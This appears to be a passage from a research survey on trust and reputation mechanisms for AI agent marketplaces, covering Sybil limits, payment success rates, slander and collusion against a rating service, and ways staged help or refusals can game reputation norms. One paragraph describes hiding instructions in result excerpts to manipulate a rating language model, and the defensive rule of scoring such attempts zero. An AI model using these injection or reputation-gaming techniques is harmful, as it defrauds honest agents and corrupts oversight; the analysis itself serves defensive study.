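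If honest agents extend a total of 20 units of trust to an attacker's group, they can never have more than 20 units at risk at one time, whether the group has four identities or 10,000. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities (Sybils), the amount at risk stayed at this limit, but under a policy that simply added up positive feedback, it grew in proportion to the number of Sybils.

The limit also blocks honest payments. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and allowed each payment to use up to eight chains of up to ten links. Only 50% of payment requests succeeded, and 44% would have failed under any setting because the network had too little trust. On an artificial network with 8,192 participants and more trust between them, every request succeeded.

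Approving a simple payment on Ethereum costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in fees, which is 4 to 21 times the median payment in the x402 data that Ramji and colleagues used. At these prices, AgentValve suits larger purchases.

The guarantee limits how much honest agents can lose at one time, but not their total losses over the years. If Gita does not notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, the trust becomes available again and Finn can cheat someone else. A patient attacker can also build up trust through honest service and then cheat on a larger scale, much like the agents in Gatta and colleagues' model that abandoned a good name.

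Attackers can also lie as buyers, using up trust between honest agents by falsely reporting failures. If chains have at most ten links, attackers can destroy at most nine units of trust for each unit they have paid to honest agents. They can also tie up trust repeatedly by making payments and never reporting the outcome. The system needs a founding group of agents that everyone can assume are honest.

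### Community ratings under attack

Cairn, the rating service that gives recent ratings more weight, limits the effect of any single lie. One rating of zero lowers a new agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. Chard and colleagues simulated several kinds of attack, including slanderers that rated everyone zero and groups that praised their own members and condemned everyone else.

Slanderers did little harm until they approached half of all raters, at which point Cairn wrongly flagged almost every honest agent. Cairn detected colluding groups only while they were a minority, and an attacker can create its own majority where identities are nearly free. If the flagged reviewers on Base were all working together, they would outnumber the others by more than nine to one, and Cairn's method would fail.

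Excluding low-rated agents can make bad agents harder to detect. When callers chose agents at random, Cairn identified persistently bad ones almost perfectly, scoring 1.00 on a measure where 1 is best. When callers avoided every agent with a low score or too few ratings, the measure fell to 0.07. Agents that nobody used received no further ratings, so evidence against them never accumulated. A reputation system therefore needs some callers to keep testing agents that others avoid.

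Attackers can also target the language models that write ratings. Cairn can use a small model to judge each dealing from an excerpt of the result, and an attacker could hide instructions in that excerpt. Chard and colleagues tell the model to give any such attempt a zero.

A language model used Cairn's scoring guide to judge three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and flagged 18 attempts to insert instructions. An agent's average score had almost no correlation with its upvotes (0.03) or its karma (0.02), the platform's measure of standing. Median karma was 117 among agents with low scores and 116 among those with high scores.

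On Moltbook, popularity is a poor guide to the quality of an agent's comments, at least when a language model judges that quality. The data do not show how many parties ran the accounts or whether anyone bought votes.

### Which judging rules are easiest to exploit?

None of these studies tests the assessment rules against liars that choose their targets. The answers below are inferences from how the rules work.

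Suppose an attacker convinces everyone except Gita that Finn is bad. As with an honest shared mistake, Gita can help Finn without losing her good reputation under Simple Standing, but not under Stern Judging. Under Image Scoring, agents that believe the lie and refuse to help Finn lose their good reputations. Under Shunning, every donor that meets Finn is judged bad whether or not it helps him, so one lie can damage many reputations.

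Simple Standing offers no such protection against false praise. Gita loses her good reputation under all four rules if she refuses to cooperate with Finn when everyone except her believes he is good. Attackers facing a lenient rule would therefore do better to praise their accomplices than to slander their rivals.

An attacker can also stage the acts that observers judge. If one owner controls Finn and a second agent, Finn can help that agent at no real loss to the owner. Image Scoring counts any such help as good. Under all of the leading eight norms, Finn can also use this help to restore a bad reputation. Under L1, L2, Simple Standing and L5, this works whatever the second agent's reputation is, while under the other four, the second agent must have a good reputation.

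An even easier method works under four of the leading eight norms, including Simple Standing and Stern Judging. The owner keeps an accomplice with a bad reputation, and Finn regains a good one by refusing to help the accomplice. This does not work under L1, L2, L7 or L8, where a bad donor stays bad when it refuses to help a bad recipient, as Schmid and colleagues require.

Agents can exploit rules that sample several acts by padding their records with staged help. Suppose Finn refuses every outsider, but half of his record is staged help that observers accept as good. Under "look twice, forgive once", an observer picks two acts at random and judges him good if at least one of them looks good. The observer will see at least one staged act 75% of the time. If 90% of his record is staged, the chance rises to 99%.

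Weighting acts by payments to outsiders, as Anduin does, would make staged help expensive under any of these rules. It would not deter staged refusals, because a refusal involves no payment. Rules such as L1 and L7, which do not let a bad agent regain a good reputation by refusing to help, are therefore preferable where identities are easy to create.
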